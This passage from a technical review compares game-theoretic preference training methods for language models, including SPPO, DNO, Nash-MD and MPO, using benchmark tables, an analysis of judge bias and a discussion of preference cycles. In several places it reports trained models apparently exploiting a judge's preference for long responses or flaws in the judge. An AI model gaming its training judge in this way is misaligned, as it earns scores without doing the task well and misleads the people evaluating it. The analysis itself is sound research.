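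### From 100 responses to a language model

A uniform policy over 100 responses gives each one a probability of 1%, so even modest sampling will draw them all. This avoids the coverage problem that can leave INPO stuck at its reference. The simulations also have no prompts, so they don't show how an update on one prompt affects the answers to another. Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues instead feed random noise into a three-layer network with a hidden width of ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on a language model will solve the regularised games, even approximately.

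The preference table is also always correct, so the penalty can only hold the policy back from the equilibrium and never protects it from a judge that overrates strange text. This favours methods without a fixed reference. A fairer test would train on a table with deliberate errors, larger for responses that are rare under the reference, and measure the gap using the correct table.

The learning rates are hard to compare too. Liu and colleagues use η = 0.3 in the three-response game but η = 500 for much of their language-model training. Three exact rounds at η = 500 could move a policy much further than three rounds of the simulation, but the inner loop on a real network stops well before completing them. Developers therefore can't use the simulations' round counts to determine how many rounds a language model needs.

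## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

Experimenters can't measure a language model's duality gap directly, so they use a strong language model to compare the trained model's responses with those of other models. By that measure, three or four rounds of game-based training clearly improve small language models. The advantage over DPO is smaller, and it is harder to interpret because the compared models often differ in data, tuning and response length as well as in training method.

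Many of the experiments use AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. A judge compares the model's response to each prompt with one from a fixed opponent, and by default GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent. Judges tend to prefer longer responses, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to adjust for length. With 805 prompts, the raw win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.8 percentage points.

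### DNO and the answers of a stronger model

The most recent results are for the practical version of DNO, which Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and ran on two open models in the second half of 2024. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote five responses to each of about 21,000 new prompts. GPT-4o wrote a sixth and scored all six from 0 to 6. The team paired responses that scored at least 5 with responses that usually scored at least two points lower. They then trained Llama on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the model from the start of the round as the reference policy.

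In the evaluation, GPT-4o was both the opponent and the judge, so the figures below are not comparable with other AlpacaEval results.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| DPO on existing responses | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
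| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |

DNO's eight-point lead over DPO is not evidence for the game-theoretic formulation, because practical DNO uses DPO's loss and the two runs used different data. The DPO run made three passes over older responses from a pool of 17 models, while DNO used new responses in every round and also GPT-4o's answers.

GPT-4o's answers seem to account for much of the lead. In a separate set of runs, removing them lowered the length-controlled win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same rate as DPO on existing responses. But the raw win rate fell by less than one point. The model trained with GPT-4o's answers wrote responses averaging 5,324 characters, twice the average without them. The measured benefit therefore depends on the length adjustment, which Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated for responses this long.

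The test was also confounded because GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, scored all of them, and then served as both opponent and judge. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues of judges that favour models trained on related data. By that study's measure, the bias averaged about 24% when the judge itself had generated the data, and 3% to 9% when a model from the same family had. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the scorer, DNO's gain over the starting model shrank from 13.6 points to 8.4. Llama's scoring may have been worse, or the trained model's answers may have matched GPT-4o's preferences less closely.

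The second model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, improved its length-controlled score from 6.8% to 18.4%. Its average response length grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. Its score against an older version of GPT-4 stopped improving after the second round.

The original DNO experiments, from 2024, had the same structure but used GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4o. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had a raw win rate of 25.0%, compared with 18.2% for DPO on existing data. Controlling for length reduced the lead to about three points, 22.6% to 19.5%. A run with ten times as many prompts and six rounds reached 33%.

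### SPPO against repeated DPO

An early experiment gives a better-controlled comparison. In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds with each of SPPO, DPO and IPO. Each round used about 20,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The current model wrote five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Training used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. For each method, the team chose the settings with the best PairRM win rate on held-out prompts.

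The table gives length-controlled win rates on the standard version of AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 17.11%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |
| Repeated DPO | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| Repeated IPO | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |

After one round, the three methods score within about a point of each other, which is well within sampling error. This fits the result that their losses push the model in the same direction at the start of a round. SPPO's lead comes from the later rounds, when it keeps improving and the other two get worse. Length doesn't explain its lead over DPO, because the two models' final responses are almost equally long.

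SPPO also receives more information than DPO and IPO, since its loss uses estimated win rates while theirs use only which response won. This difference probably matters little, because SPPO's final score was almost unchanged, at 28.26%, when Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from just the two selected responses instead of all five.

The DPO baseline may have been weak. An outside team had already released Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, which was trained with three rounds of DPO using the same starting model, prompts and judge. It scores 26.39%, four points above the baseline, although the two DPO runs used nearly the same training setup. That gap is twice SPPO's lead over the outside model. On other tests, SPPO and the outside model score closer to each other than to the baseline.

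| Test | Starting model | Wu and colleagues' DPO | Outside DPO model | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 14.7% | 23.4% | 30.2% | 31.0% |
| MT-Bench, 80 conversations scored out of 10 | 7.51 | 7.09 | 7.58 | 7.59 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, average of six tests | 65.7 | 64.5 | 66.3 | 66.4 |

SPPO has a clearer lead on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, where it scores 23.3 to the outside model's 20.7. The outside model's responses are about a quarter longer.

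According to PairRM, the judge used in training, SPPO beats IPO in the first two rounds but loses to it in the last. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long responses. If so, IPO was better at the game both methods were playing, and SPPO did better on AlpacaEval partly because it exploited the judge less. They attribute this difference to the regularisation in the multiplicative weights framework, but that regularisation doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. SPPO's loss may have moved the network less, or in a different direction, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

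Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and raised its length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%, but they report no DPO run from that model. For other 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, Tsai and colleagues cite results of 42.6% with INPO and 44.7% with SimPO. INPO started from a supervised fine-tuned model and used an open judge, without GPT-4. SimPO, a relative of DPO that also assumes a score for each response, started from the Instruct model. The starting models and training data differ too much to rank the methods, but SimPO's result shows that a method can score high on this benchmark without treating training as a game.

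### Summaries written with Nash-MD

The first language-model test of Nash learning compared it with RLHF instead of DPO. Munos and colleagues fine-tuned a T5X-L model to summarise texts from the TL;DR dataset. They trained a 3-billion-parameter judge for Nash-MD on about 93,000 human comparisons, and a reward model of the same size for RLHF on the same data. The judge's predictions matched human choices on about 78% of test comparisons, and the reward model's on about 76%. All methods ran for 10,000 gradient steps. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model that was not used in training, then compared the summaries.

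The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred each model to the RLHF model, depending on the reference policy's weight in Nash-MD's opponent mixture. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 2.3 points.

| Weight of the reference in the opponent | Preferred to the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
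| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

Zeng and colleagues quote the 59.8% figure in their 2026 tutorial, but it is the best result from eight settings. The theory does not obviously explain the dip at 0.25, and the dip is larger than the margin of error, which suggests that two training runs can differ by several points by chance. Munos and colleagues write that the goal was "not to show the superiority of a method over another one". They point out that the two approaches learn from different models of human preference, and they did little tuning.

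The result also depends heavily on the judge. Self-play beats RLHF 74.1% of the time according to the judge used in training, with the KL penalty included, but loses slightly according to PaLM 2, without the penalty. The best Nash-MD setting drops from 76.9% to 59.8%. Part of each drop may come from leaving out the penalty, and part from training that suited the original judge.

The model trained against a fixed opponent did surprisingly badly. It was trained only to beat the starting model, yet PaLM 2 preferred it to that model only 94.3% of the time, compared with 98.3% for self-play and 99.0% for RLHF. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited flaws in the training judge. But it also scored lower than self-play under that judge, 93.3% to 98.1% with the penalty included, so it hadn't optimised its own objective well. A weak training signal is the likelier problem. Once nearly every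 response beats the opponent, the comparisons barely distinguish good responses from excellent ones. In self-play the opponent improves too, so the comparisons stay informative. This would be a practical reason to use self-play even if the policy never came near an equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues also tested a running average of the network's weights as an easily computed substitute for the average policy. In PaLM 2's comparisons, the averaged network beat the final one 65.9% of the time in one setting but only 48.0% in another. The best Nash-MD model beat both averaged networks. Averaging weights is not the same as mixing policies, so this experiment doesn't test the theorem about the average policy.

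### MPO and the value of a moving opponent

Wang and colleagues tested whether MPO, which changes the reference policy during training, makes a model safer. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on example answers, then ran three rounds of MPO on prompts from two safety datasets. A separate model, not used in training, scored each response, with lower scores for safer responses.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless |
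|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |
| MPO without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 |

GPT-4o's judgments showed the same trend. It preferred the third-round model to the starting model in 79.5% of cases and the starting model in 9.6%, with the rest tied. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 questions, so the margin of error is wide, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

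The run without self-play used as many prompts as MPO's three rounds combined, but performed only about as well as MPO did after its first round. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy can overfit to a fixed opponent. As in the summarisation experiment, a weak training signal would explain the result equally well. GPT-4o judged 54.2% of the comparisons between this model and the starting model to be ties, which looks more like the result of a model that had stopped improving than of one that had learned to exploit its opponent.

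Another run kept the reference fixed and did worse than MPO. Wang and colleagues think this confirms that a fixed reference leads only to the regularised equilibrium. But a moving reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, so lowering the penalty with a fixed reference might have produced the same gain.

Another variant puts the KL penalty in the reward instead of the loss. In theory the two versions make the same update, but after three rounds the variant's cost on PKU-SafeRLHF was −4.81, compared with −11.38 for MPO. The comparison is not exact because the variant's penalty coefficient was a tenth of MPO's. However, Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in a test of general ability and conclude that the two versions perform very differently. The theorem cannot predict this difference because it applies equally to both.

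MPO had little effect on general benchmarks. Four rounds of MPO on Llama-3-8B, with 30,000 prompts in total, raised the model's average score on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard from 33.16 to 33.95. Its score on BBH, a test of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 48.5 to 51.4, while its score on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell from 42.3 to 40.9. Preference training isn't designed to teach such skills, so one would expect a small change.

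On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark built from real user queries, MPO beat both PPO and repeated DPO. All methods began with the same model and used judges or reward models trained on the same comparisons. However, Wang and colleagues ran the two baselines with mostly default settings, and repeated DPO improved when its pairs were chosen from eight samples instead of four, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

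### Tuning and reproduction

Ordinary training choices can change results by more than the difference between SPPO and the better DPO model. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates for each method, and the choice changed the win rate against an older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points. Their runs of SPPO and online DPO ended at 31.3% and 29.9%, below the starting model's 31.7%. They tuned only the learning rate and draw no conclusion about either method. INPO was also sensitive to training settings in the exploration experiments described earlier, where it collapsed under larger steps and a weaker penalty.

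Each round of DNO trains on new pairs and some pairs from earlier rounds. When Tsai and colleagues removed the earlier pairs from a run that started with supervised fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate fell from 44.9% to 35.0%. This supports the idea that a model trained only on new pairs can return to giving responses that earlier rounds had penalised. Exact multiplicative weights updates would not need the old pairs, because each update keeps the effect of all the earlier ones, whereas a network trained by gradient steps can lose that effect.

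By contrast, the number of responses per prompt had little effect. The length-controlled win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0% with one, three, five or seven responses. More samples give better estimates of the win rates in the theorem, but practical DNO uses the samples only to find pairs with a clear winner. The number of training pairs also changed, from about 6,700 with one response to 69,000 with seven, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling error.

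Tsai and colleagues report only single runs and treat differences of a few points as suggestive. To test directly whether repeated rounds help, they propose training DPO once on the pairs from DNO's first round, with as many updates and the same range of prompts as the full procedure. If this did as well as three rounds, the gain would not come from fresh responses. A similar test of SPPO would give DPO the same responses, judge and tuning budget in every round, repeat both runs several times, and use an evaluator unrelated to the training judge.

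Others can try these methods with open software. Wu and colleagues released their code for SPPO, and Wang and colleagues built MPO on the public code for Safe RLHF, an earlier safety-training method. Tsai and colleagues found no public implementation of DNO and no earlier independent reproduction on other models. They wrote their own implementation with TRL, Hugging Face's open training library. Practical DNO uses the ordinary DPO loss, so most of the new work was generating, scoring and selecting the preference pairs.

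### Three rounds at a learning rate of 1,000

Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000 for three rounds, although SPPO's theorem assumes an η proportional to 1/√T. Even for a run that short, the bound derived earlier is tightest at a much smaller η, about 4.3 with 1,000 possible responses and a uniform start, and about 19 for the rival that always gives the same 200-token response. At η = 1,000, one term of the bound on the margin is already 125, although no margin can exceed one half.

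Each round made one pass over 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, or about 310 gradient steps, which almost certainly left the network far short of the update that η = 1,000 calls for. An experimenter could find the effective learning rate by plotting the change in each response's log-probability against its win rate. If the points lay close to a straight line, the network would have made a multiplicative weights update with η equal to the line's slope. Scattered points would mean that the round was not a multiplicative weights update.

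One theoretical guarantee does apply to short runs. As Tsai and colleagues recount, an exact update always produces a policy that beats the previous one:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1}, π_t) / η.

The new policy should win at least half the time against the old one, because it maximises that win rate minus the penalty, and leaving the policy unchanged would already score one half. The SPPO experiment fits this prediction, since PairRM preferred each new round's model to the previous one. But PairRM showed the same preference with DPO and IPO, so this result isn't evidence that the game-based method is better.

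A policy can also beat the previous one without being closer to equilibrium. In the hand-worked cycle, the updated policy beats the original 50.2% of the time even though its duality gap is larger. A series of models that each beat the last could therefore be converging or cycling.

Running enough rounds for the theorem to give a useful guarantee is infeasible. Tsai and colleagues needed 35 to 45 hours on four A100 processors and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o to run three DNO rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. At roughly 13 hours per round, the 34,500 rounds in the earlier average-policy example would take about 50 years.

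### How far the trained models are from equilibrium

The most direct test would be to train a new rival to beat the final model, but none of these experiments did this. Tsai and colleagues also state that they never evaluated the mixture of all rounds' models, which is the policy DNO's guarantee applies to. The published comparisons still give a lower bound on the duality gap according to each judge. The bound in the table is calculated from the strongest rival in each set of results.

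| Model | Strongest rival tested | Judge | Rival's win rate | Gap is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: starting model | RLHF | PaLM 2 | 99.0% | 0.98 |
| Summaries: RLHF | Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | PaLM 2 | 59.8% | 0.20 |
| Summaries: self-play | Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | PaLM 2 | 59.2% | 0.18 |
| Summaries: Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | Nash-MD, weight 0.375 | PaLM 2 | 47.0% | 0 |
| Mistral-7B before SPPO | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 85.3% | 0.71 |
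| Mistral-7B after SPPO | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B after SPPO | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 60.2% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after DNO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 51.7% | 0.03 |

A small model may lose to GPT-4 Turbo because training stopped early or because its network can't produce answers that good with any weights, and the figures for SPPO and DNO don't separate these causes. In the second case, the model could lose even at the equilibrium of the game restricted to policies its network can represent. IPO's final model beat SPPO's, which is better evidence about whether training reached an equilibrium. Both models use the same network, and PairRM was the judge in training, so SPPO's final policy was not an equilibrium even of the restricted game.

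The length-controlled win rate of SPPO's model also rises, from 28.5% to 32.1%, when PairRM picks the best of 16 responses. At an equilibrium of the game that PairRM defines, all the policy's responses would tie on average against the policy, so PairRM would not favor any of them. The gain therefore suggests that further training with PairRM could still have improved the policy, though this evidence is indirect because GPT-4 Turbo judged the test.

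The evidence of being near equilibrium is strongest for the best Nash-MD model, since none of the 13 other models in the comparison beats it. But all of them started from the same model, and none was trained against the best Nash-MD model. If PaLM 2's preferences were exactly those in the results, always choosing this model would be an equilibrium of the game restricted to these 14 models.

A proper test would be to freeze the final model and train a copy to beat it, using the same judge and roughly the same amount of training as another round. The copy's win rate would give a lower bound on the gap in the game the model had been playing. A low win rate would be only weak evidence of a small gap, because the copy might have trained badly. In the summarisation experiment, the model trained to beat the starting policy did so less often than models trained against a different opponent. Experimenters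 would therefore need to train several rivals, with different starting points and settings, and should report the strongest one's win rate.

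## Measured preference cycles and rival solution concepts

If scores fit people's preferences, reward training without a penalty has the same solution as the original game. The case for the game therefore rests largely on preferences that scores cannot express, especially cycles. Researchers have found cycles in the preferences of people and language-model judges and in pooled ratings, but many of these cycles come from noise or from how the researchers built the data.

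### Cycles within one person

In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beats the second on two of the three qualities, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Seventeen students made cyclic choices, all in that direction. Careless choices would have produced some cycles in the other direction.

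The class as a whole also formed a cycle, with majorities of 39 to 23, 57 to 5 and 33 to 29. Without the 17 students whose own preferences were cyclic, the second partner beats both of the others and the cycle disappears, so the group cycle came from cycles within individuals.

In 1969, Amos Tversky tested people's choices between five gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. He predicted that people would take the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart. Eight people chose between each pair 20 times, and most showed this pattern. But Tversky had picked them from a group of 18 because they had shown signs of it in a first session. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight.

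Both experiments used options designed to produce cycles, so their rates say little about ordinary answers to a prompt.

### Cycles in language-model judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare three models' responses to each AlpacaEval instruction, two at a time. Judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the team ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences formed a cycle on 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar.

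For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, the figure was 21% to 23%. Coin flips would give 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. Swapping the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, so most of its cycles are probably noise. GPT-4 Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that it weighs different criteria in different comparisons. Both judges are old, so these rates may not hold for current models.

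The win rates between 20 models contained no cycle when averaged over all instructions. But the preference game has a separate equilibrium for each prompt, and an average can hide cycles on individual prompts.

A judge that switches between consistent rankings can also seem to have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explores this explanation. Suppose that for each comparison, a judge uses either the ranking A, B, C or the ranking B, C, A, with equal probability. If it judges each pair once, its verdicts will form a cycle a quarter of the time. But the preference function contains no cycle, because A ties with both B and C. Counts based on single verdicts can therefore overstate how often the game has cycles.

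*ELSPR* (2025) treats cycles as a defect in a judge's training data and tries to remove them. This makes sense when position bias causes the cycles, because game-based training would otherwise solve a game that partly reflects the order of the responses in the prompt. But the same cleaning could also remove cycles that reflect real disagreement.

### Cycles from pooling

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) report the highest rate of preference cycles, with at least one cycle in 57% of prompts when each prompt had 20 responses. They trained five reward models on HelpSteer2, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their judge measures the preference for one response over another as the share of the five models that score it higher. Each model ranks responses consistently, so cycles arise only from combining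 the models' preferences.

That figure makes cycles seem more common than they are, because 20 responses contain 1,140 groups of three and a single cycle anywhere is enough for a prompt to count. About 77% of prompts had fewer than ten cycles of any length. If the five models had ranked the responses independently at random, about 79 groups of three would have formed cycles on a typical prompt. A cycle among weaker responses also does not affect the equilibrium when one response beats all the others.

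The five "annotators" are aspects of quality rather than people, and Pásztor and colleagues counted shorter and simpler answers as better, which often conflicts with helpfulness. Three of the reward models predicted the held-out ratings only 59% to 61% of the time, so some cycles probably reflect their errors. None of these studies measured how often the preferences of a large group of people form cycles over ordinary language-model answers, which is the evidence needed to justify the game.

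### A judge that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the general preference model (GPM), which gives each response a vector instead of a score. In two dimensions, the log-odds that response a beats response b are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If the second coordinate is always 1, this reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. But three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each response beats the next about 70% of the time. With enough dimensions, such vectors can represent any table of preferences. The model also processes each response only once, while a judge that reads two responses together needs a separate run for every pair.

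To test GPM, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback by comparing each pair in a group of three responses on a different quality. On four such datasets, GPM predicted every held-out comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. A ranking can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so Bradley–Terry models could score at most 67%. The result shows that GPM can learn cycles, but because these cycles were constructed, it doesn't show that real data contain them.

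GPM also did better on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, where its best version raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench mostly tests one pair of responses per prompt, and scores can express any preference between two responses, so the gain probably comes from easier fitting or better generalisation.

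*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) finds that two-dimensional GPM fails to learn a three-response cycle when a fourth response beats all three. This happens because, in two dimensions, the vectors of all the responses that one response beats must lie on the same side of a line through the origin, and vectors on one side of such a line cannot form a cycle. The limitation matters because a few good responses ranked above worse ones that form cycles is a plausible pattern for text.

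Using a better judge did not clearly improve the policy. Replacing a 2-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry judge with GPM raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate after three rounds of SPPO from 42.1% to 45.6%, but lowered its length-controlled rate from 40.0% to 36.1%. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the same change raised the raw rate by less than one percentage point and lowered the length-controlled rate by three. Responses were longer with GPM at both judge sizes.

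### The equilibrium as a voting rule

Even if cycles are rare, voting theory offers reasons to prefer the equilibrium. For a fixed prompt and list of responses, the equilibrium of the original game is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that choosing a maximal lottery is the only randomised voting rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms. No ordinary voting rule can satisfy all of these fairness conditions unless it is dictatorial.

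Suppose every response in a group S beats every response outside it. A policy that sometimes answers from outside S loses to a version of itself that answers only from S, because that version ties with the original's answers from S and beats the rest. The Nash equilibrium therefore uses only responses from S, a property called Smith consistency.

The equilibrium also respects unanimity when each person's preferences are consistent. If everyone prefers A to B, A does at least as well as B against every other response, so replacing B with A improves any policy that uses B. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that when the reward has to be a linear function of fixed features, reward training can score B above A even though everyone prefers A. The comparison is a little unfair, since a learned pairwise judge can make mistakes too.

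Adding exact copies of a response affects reward training, because each copy raises the average win rate of whatever beats that response, as in the earlier example with three types of people. The equilibrium stays the same, except that the copies share the original response's probability.

Adding a near-copy of a response can change the equilibrium abruptly. Suppose A beats B 50.1% of the time, so the equilibrium policy always outputs A. Now add A′, a near-copy of A that beats A 50.1% of the time but loses to B by the same margin. The three responses form a cycle, and B's probability rises from zero to one third. The change matters little in this example because the responses almost tie. Reward training can resist near-copies if it weights each response in the loss according to how different it is from the others, but the developer must then choose how to measure that difference.

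Game-based training with a fixed reference lacks some of these properties. The regularised equilibrium assigns some probability to every response the reference can produce, even one that loses to all the others.

### Average welfare in the worst case

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well people fare on average. Each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another are κ times the difference in their values, with the same κ for everyone. Distortion is the highest average value that any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average value of the trained policy, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

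With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of the Nash equilibrium is at most

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ).

The proof takes a few lines. Let V(π) be the average value of a policy's responses. The S-shaped curve that turns value differences into choices is steepest at zero, where its slope is κ/4. Bounding it by straight lines gives

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ (κ/4) · ( V(π) − V(π′) / D(κ) ).

An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the policy with the highest average value. If π′ is that policy, the left side is at least zero, so V(π) is at least V(π′)/D(κ).

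No method can guarantee a distortion smaller than D(κ) if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose a small minority values response A at 1 and the other responses at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and the other responses at some tiny amount. The group sizes can be set so that every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The data then do not distinguish A from the other responses, although its average value is up to D(κ) times that of any of them. If each person makes several comparisons, the lower bound still applies to voting rules that rarely choose a response that loses to all the others.

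| Limit on leaving the reference | Nash equilibrium | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | D(κ), about κ/2 for large κ | Between about κ and order κ² |
| KL limit | D(κ) | Can grow exponentially in κ |

At κ = 5, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. The equilibrium then guarantees at least 39% of the best possible average value. Without a KL limit, the guarantee for RLHF is 16%.

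The exponential result comes from an example with three responses. Nearly all comparisons that involve A or B are against C, a popular response that the reference policy almost never gives. A tiny minority loves B, so B does slightly better than A against C and gets a higher score, even though A is far better on average. The KL limit prevents RLHF from choosing C, so it picks B. The example requires comparison data very unlike the reference policy's responses. When the data matches those responses, Gölz and colleagues know of no example worse than about κ. Online DPO may be closer to such a match because it draws its pairs from the current policy.

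The theorems cover one prompt at a time and require a finite list of responses and an exact equilibrium. With limited data, the error grows as the rarest response appears less often in the comparisons, so the guarantee has the same coverage problem as the earlier ones when applied to text. The theorems also compare worst cases, so RLHF may do better than the equilibrium for a particular population.

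### Three objections to the equilibrium

When no response beats or ties with all the others, the equilibrium must randomise. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a language model on a population with cyclic preferences over three colours, and it learned to give each colour about 33% of the time. Randomising preserves the disagreement, but Pásztor and colleagues argue that it is undesirable where users need consistent answers. Koriyama and Liang add that preparing for the worst possible rival is pessimistic and may be the wrong aim for a model that will never face one.

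The equilibrium also ignores how strongly people prefer a response, except where this affects how reliably they choose it. Suppose κ = 5, 55% of people value A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the other 45% value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins 51% of comparisons, so the equilibrium always gives A, although B's average value is 0.45 and A's is only 0.275. Reward training without a penalty also always gives A, so this example is no reason to prefer reward training. Measuring the strength of preferences requires richer data. Halpern and colleagues report that under some assumptions two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population, and that response times can also show how strong a preference is.

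The equilibrium also depends on which responses are available. In the 70% cycle, removing C changes the equilibrium from choosing each response one third of the time to always choosing A. A new response changes the equilibrium only if it beats the current equilibrium policy, whereas under reward training any addition to the comparisons can change the ranking. In practice, the responses available to a language model are those it produces often enough to learn from.

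### Letting one policy reply to another

Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomising by having the players move in turn. A leader gives a response y, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one, y′. The leader's payoff is the chance that its own response still wins. With a KL penalty on each player, the follower's solution is

ω(y′ | y) ∝ ω_ref(y′ | y) exp( P(y′ ≻ y) / τ_F ),

where ω_ref is the follower's reference policy and τ_F the strength of its penalty. The leader's solution has the RLHF form, with the response's chance of beating the follower's reply as its score. Neither formula depends on its own answer, as the Nash condition does.

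Without penalties, the leader picks the response whose worst defeat is narrowest, which can be a poor choice. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with 90% majorities, and D loses to each of them 55% of the time. The leader picks D, although the Nash equilibrium never does. The method therefore relies on the follower to improve the first answer.

The follower is useful when a user can ask for another attempt. Suppose the preferences of three equally common types of people combine into a cycle over three responses, and one user wants A. Three independent samples from the Nash equilibrium include A 70% of the time. A follower that always gives the response that beats the last one covers the whole cycle in three attempts, so it always includes A. Koriyama and Liang propose a related method that repeatedly samples an improvement on the last response. They prove that its long-run policy nearly matches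 the regularised Nash equilibrium when preferences are close to transitive.

The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, replaces the multiplicative weights step with simultaneous gradient steps, with a larger step for the follower. Each response is scored against a reply written to beat it, rather than against independent samples from the policy. One network plays both leader and follower, and a different prompt is used when it must improve an earlier answer. The exact version of the algorithm has a guarantee only for the average policy.

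In an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the leader tied with Nash-MD, at 50.3%. The follower beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time and its own leader 60.5%. A second attempt alone doesn't explain the follower's advantage, because the Nash-MD model did not improve its answers when asked to revise them. But these tests used the same judge as training.

In a larger test, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower, compared with 33.4% for a DPO model from the same starting point. The DPO model beat both on raw win rate, at 40.2%. The follower scored 61.9% on following precise instructions, down from the starting model's 67.5%.

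### More than two players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that training against a single opponent can't capture the variety of real preferences. In their method, MNPO, each of n players updates against all the others:

π_i,t+1(y) ∝ [ Π π_j,t(y) ]^(1/(n−1)) exp( (η/(n−1)) Σ P(y ≻ π_j,t) ),

where the product and the sum run over the other players. The update starts from the geometric mixture of the opponents and uses the average win rate against them. If all the players start from the same policy, they stay identical, and the formula reduces to ordinary multiplicative weights. Adding players then changes nothing.

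The practical version differs by using the model's own earlier versions as opponents. Averaging over past policies makes training smoother but doesn't remove the outward spiral. If the opponents are the last two policies, weighted equally, and η = 1, we can calculate that each lap near the equilibrium of the 70% cycle increases the distance from it by about 38%, compared with 44% for the ordinary update.

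Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge in testing.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
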